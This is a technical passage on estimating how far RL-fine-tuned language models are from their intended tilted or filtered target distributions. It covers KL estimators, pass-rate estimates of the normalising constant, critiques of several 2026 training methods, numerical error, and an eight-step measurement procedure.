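The Rao–Blackwellised estimate of KL(π‖a) takes a lot of memory for long answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer requires 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose calculating the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens at each position and estimating the rest from one sampled token. This estimate is unbiased for any k, and in a synthetic test its gradients had less error than those based on a single sampled token. Leaving out the remaining tokens is simpler but makes the estimate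 biased.

### When the penalty applies to single tokens

Many training programs penalise divergence token by token, which changes the target distribution. Zhang and Ba show that the gradient of the whole-answer KL penalises each token for the divergence at every later position, while the gradient of the token-level version penalises it only for the divergence at its own position. They recommend the token-level version for reasoning models, whose answers are long and whose rewards are reliable.

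Even ideal token-level training generally does not produce the tilted target. In the four-answer example, suppose again that A and B share a first token and C and D share another. With β = 1, the token-level penalty leads to probabilities of about 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 instead of one quarter each. It slightly favours A and B because, at the first token, it leaves out the divergence that the choice between them will cause at the second. This error is small with two tokens, but in a long answer the penalty leaves out the divergence at thousands of later positions.

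Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed base model in the penalty with a moving average of the trained model's weights, so the reference changes during training. We can still measure such a model's distance from the original p, but a large distance doesn't mean the optimiser failed to optimise its actual objective.

### Pass/fail rewards

For a filter, Z is the base model's pass rate on the prompt, so we can estimate it by counting how many sampled answers pass. If 3 of 128 answers pass, the estimate is 0.023, with a relative standard error of about 57 per cent. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.07, or from −5.3 to −2.7 for log Z. If none of the 128 passes, we can say only that Z is below about 0.023, with 95 per cent confidence.

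The precision depends on the number of passing answers. Reducing the error in log Z to 0.1 nats takes about 100 of them, or some 4,200 draws at this pass rate. It therefore makes sense to sample until a fixed number k have passed, which gives roughly the same relative error, 1/√k, on every prompt. If this takes n draws, the unbiased estimate of the pass rate is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Prompts that the base model almost never solves still require a cap on n.

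The reverse KL to a filtered target is finite only if we discard the trained model's failures first. With A for its pass rate and π′ for the model after filtering, as before,

KL(π′‖p) = E_π′[log(π(x)/a(x))] − log A + log Z,

where the average is over the trained model's passing answers. For example, suppose this average is 12 nats and the model passes 60 per cent of the time. With 3 passes in 128 from the base model, the distance is 12 + 0.5 − 3.8 = 8.8 nats. The uncertainty in Z alone allows anything from about 7 to 10. Such a rough estimate of Z is enough to show that the model is far from its target, but it could not confirm a distance of 0.2.

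The forward direction, which an earlier section derived, averages log(a(x)/π(x)) over the base model's passing answers. As before, log Z cancels when we add the two directions, and here log A does too:

KL(π′‖p) + KL(p‖π′) = E_π′[log(π(x)/a(x))] + E_p[log(a(x)/π(x))].

This sum is probably the most useful single number for long answers with a pass/fail reward, because it needs no importance weights. The second average is its weak point, because three passing answers from the base model are too few to represent the whole target distribution.

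### Averaging over prompts

Prompts differ so much in difficulty that the method of averaging can determine the result. Suppose the base model passes 90 per cent of the time on one prompt and 0.1 per cent on another. The average of log Z is −3.5, but the log of the average Z is −0.8. The KL formulas use the average of log Z.

Prompts with no passes are a bigger problem because their estimated log Z is minus infinity. Leaving them out biases the results towards easy prompts and also biases the estimated pass rates of the remaining prompts upwards. If a prompt's true pass rate is 0.5 per cent, 128 draws include a pass less than half the time, and when they do, the estimated pass rate is at least 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

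Replacing a zero estimate of Z with a small constant makes the average of log Z finite, but the average then depends on the constant. Kruszewski and colleagues used a minimum of 10^−4 for Z during training, which is reasonable there. In an evaluation where a fifth of prompts had no passes, reducing the minimum from 10^−4 to 10^−6 would lower the average of log Z by 0.9 nats.

It is better to group prompts by the base model's pass rate and report those without passes separately. For prompts without passes, the upper limit on Z still gives an upper limit on KL(π′‖p), but forward KL cannot be estimated because there are no target samples. Confidence intervals for the overall average should come from resampling whole prompts, because a thousand answers to one prompt provide no information about other prompts.

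### Rough estimates of Z in training

Training methods often work with estimates of Z that would be too inaccurate for an evaluation. Kruszewski and colleagues got about the same results with four samples per problem as with 128, and their training rule helps to explain why. The rule gives each answer a signal, (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, and subtracts the average signal of the other answers to the same prompt. An error in Z therefore multiplies the update for that prompt by a constant but doesn't change its direction, except where the cap on large signals takes effect. If Z is wrong by a factor of 100, the update changes by about half a per cent at α = 0.999 and by a factor of 32 at α = 0.25. If all four answers fail, they receive the same signal and the update is zero, whatever the value of Z.

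Other methods are more sensitive to errors in log Z. Policy mirror descent trains a model in rounds, each of which uses the latest model as the base for a new tilted target. One version fits log(π(x)/a(x)) directly to r(x)/β − log Z. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when log Z is estimated from the other answers in the same group, in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. With a pass rate of 10 per cent, β = 0.05 and groups of 16, a passing answer should become 10 times as likely. But there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the other 15 answers passes. The estimate of Z is then 1, and the model is trained to make the passing answer e^20, or 485 million, times as likely. In their experiments, this version was very unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β.

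The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models avoided the problem by replacing log Z with the mean reward divided by β. That is the simplest lower bound on log Z from the section on bounds, and at a small β it is far too low. In the example it is 2, while log Z is 17.7. Xu and colleagues prove that the method then has a different ideal result, which maximises

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a) − (λ/2β) χ²(π‖a),

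where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and λ depends on how the base model's rewards are distributed. The extra penalty restrains large increases in probability, especially on hard prompts. Solving their equations for a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05 gives these results after one ideal round:

| Base pass rate | Pass rate with exact Z | Pass rate with mean reward | β of the tilted target with that pass rate |
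|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 38% | 0.24 |
| 10% | over 99.99% | 90% | 0.23 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.09 |

Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so each prompt still has a tilted target, but with its own β. Anyone who measured the distance to the target at β = 0.05 would count the intended difference in β as a training failure.

A third approach estimates log Z as the mean of log(P(x)/π(x)) over a group of the model's own answers. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this mean in place of a separate network that learns log Z, and proves that the two are equal if training reaches the target exactly. Until then, the mean is too low by an average of KL(π‖p), the distance we want to measure. If we put this estimate into the reverse KL formula using the same answers, the two terms cancel and the estimated distance is zero for every model.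 The mean can still work as a training baseline, which only needs to be a sensible reference level for the group.

### What papers on distribution matching report

GFlowRL is one of a family of methods, derived from generative flow networks, that aim to sample answers in proportion to a function of their reward. Liu and colleagues evaluated it on language models by measuring accuracy, programming ratings and diversity. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL averaged 40.9 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for GRPO. A language model judge rated the diversity of its solutions 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for GRPO. To compare directly with a known distribution, they used a synthetic mixture of three Gaussians.

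One of their experiments shows why accuracy can't be used to measure distance from the target distribution. They replaced the learned estimate of log Z in FlowRL, an earlier method, with random numbers, and average accuracy went from 35.6 to 36.2 per cent. They conclude, convincingly, that the learned estimate contributed little. The result also implies that a model's accuracy is almost no help in judging whether training used the right normalising constant.

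The target of GFlowRL is hard to determine because the loss divides each answer's log ratio by its length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if all answers have L tokens, this divides the penalty strength by L. Their default strength of 1/8 therefore becomes 1/8,000 for answers of 1,000 tokens. When lengths vary, the target no longer keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the base model. Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's answers pass, and most of these have about 1,000 tokens. Under the method's ideal result, a passing answer of 1,000 tokens becomes 100 times as likely as before, and one of 1,100 tokens about 160 times as likely. Liu and colleagues expect the distortion to be limited because lengths vary only modestly within a group, but even modest variation matters on hard prompts.

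DMPO, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents as an approximation to forward KL training, has a similar difficulty. For each group of eight answers, it calculates target shares from the rewards and a second set of shares from the model's average log-probability per token, then penalises the squared difference between the two sets. The target does not include the base model. Matching the shares perfectly would not guarantee that the model samples answers in proportion to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature, although the paper states that it would. For example, two equally rewarded answers of 200 and 400 tokens, each averaging −0.5 nats per token, have equal shares in both sets, but the model is e^100 times as likely to write the shorter one.

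The evaluation used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, where many solutions are valid but few are good. The main score compares a solution's quality with that of a conventional solver's solution. DMPO averaged 43.9 per cent on the text version, against 40.1 per cent for GRPO. On the visual version, DMPO's best of 16 attempts reached 58.3 per cent, against 51.9 per cent for GRPO. Li and colleagues take the continued gains from extra attempts as evidence that the model can still produce several good solutions, though its entropy was lower than GRPO's. The results are good evidence of better search, but they don't measure closeness to the target, and a model far from the target could show the same improvement.

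### Decoding, length limits and numerical errors

Truncated sampling can introduce a large error into an estimated divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues evaluated their models with top-p sampling at 0.99, which discards at most 1 per cent of the probability at each token. Over 1,000 tokens, the distribution of the sampled answers can differ from the model's own by up to 10 nats. This is harmless when comparing pass rates under the same settings. Sampling at a low temperature also biases the estimated divergence. If the base model's answers also come from a modified sampler, their pass rate is the Z of a different target.

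Sampling from both models at temperature 1 without truncation is safest. To evaluate the model as users see it, one can instead apply the sampler's changes to every next-token distribution and compute probabilities from the result. But with truncation, the forward KL is infinite if the target gives any probability to an answer the sampler can never produce.

A length limit also changes the target. Kruszewski and colleagues stopped answers at 1,024 tokens, and Xu and colleagues stopped them at 8,192 for the smaller of their two models. An unfinished answer usually counts as a failure, so the base model's pass rate is the share of its answers that finish correctly within the limit. The resulting target is legitimate as long as both models have the same limit. The KL over the first 1,024 tokens is also a lower bound on the KL over complete answers. But if training has taught a model to write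 shorter answers, raising the limit may increase Z but barely change the trained model's pass rate.

Numerical errors add up over a long answer too. Laboratories often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. Independent errors of 0.01 nats per token partly cancel, but still leave a typical error of 1 nat over the same length. Liu and colleagues correct for these differences by reweighting samples during training, and Kruszewski and colleagues trained in a 16-bit number format that reduces them. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models. They use only some of their parameters for each token, and tiny numerical differences can change which ones they use.

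For an evaluation, the remedy is to recompute the log-probabilities of all answers under both models with the same program and precision. Two controls measure the remaining error. The first is to score the same answers with the program that generated them, which shows how much the two programs' log-probabilities differ. The second is to run the whole procedure with a second copy of the base model in place of the trained one, which should give a KL(π‖a) of zero.

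### Models that give no log-probabilities

Some commercial models return only text, but we can still estimate both models' pass rates if we can sample from the base model and check the answers. The trained model's failure rate is a lower bound on its TVD from the filtered target. The base model's passing answers are exact samples from the target, so we can compare them with the trained model's passing answers by method, final result or any other attribute, as in the previous section.

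A classifier can detect differences that no one thought to look for. We train it to tell the two sets of passing answers apart, then test it on equal numbers of new answers from each. If its accuracy is c, the TVD between the filtered model and the target is at least 2c − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 80 per cent implies a TVD of at least 0.6. An accuracy near 50 per cent is only weak evidence of a match, since a better classifier might still tell them apart.

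Repeated answers can also give a lower bound on the TVD. On one Lean problem, the GRPO model in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16, so the probability of sampling that proof was above 80 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If that proof makes up a tenth of the base model's correct proofs, the TVD is at least 0.7. The proof was also highly probable under the base model, so checking whether each answer is probable under the base model would not have detected the collapse.

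Without access to the base model, we can't measure fidelity at all. A sample then shows only how varied the model's answers are.

### A measurement procedure

The following steps are for a pass/fail reward:

1. Define the target before sampling. Report the base model, the filter, the prompts and the length limit, and whether training used a token-level penalty, length normalisation or a moving reference.
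2. Sample from the base model at temperature 1 without truncation until 20 answers pass, up to a cap such as 2,000 draws. Report the number of passes and draws for each prompt, with a confidence interval for Z, and the number of prompts with no passes.
3. Sample at least several hundred answers per prompt from the trained model in the same way. Report its pass rate, the average length and the share of answers that reached the limit.
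4. Score all answers under both models with one program. Report the results of the two controls.
5. Calculate KL(π‖a) per whole answer and per token. Report both, together with −log Z, which is the distance from the base to a perfect match.
6. Calculate KL(π′‖p), KL(p‖π′) and their sum for each prompt. Report the −log A due to failures separately.
7. Compare the methods or final results in the two sets of passing answers. Report any that are common in the base model's set and absent from the trained model's, since the averages in step 6 may rest on only 20 target samples.
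8. Group the prompts by base pass rate. Report the median and the worst prompts in each group as well as the mean, with intervals from resampling prompts, and give only limits for prompts with no passes.

For a graded reward, the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's answers replaces the pass count in step 2, and evaluators should report the effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total. Steps 3 to 5 stay the same, and the reverse KL is log Ẑ + KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(x)]/β. If a few answers dominate the average, evaluators should report only a lower bound on the distance or, for two trained models, the difference between their distances in nats per answer.
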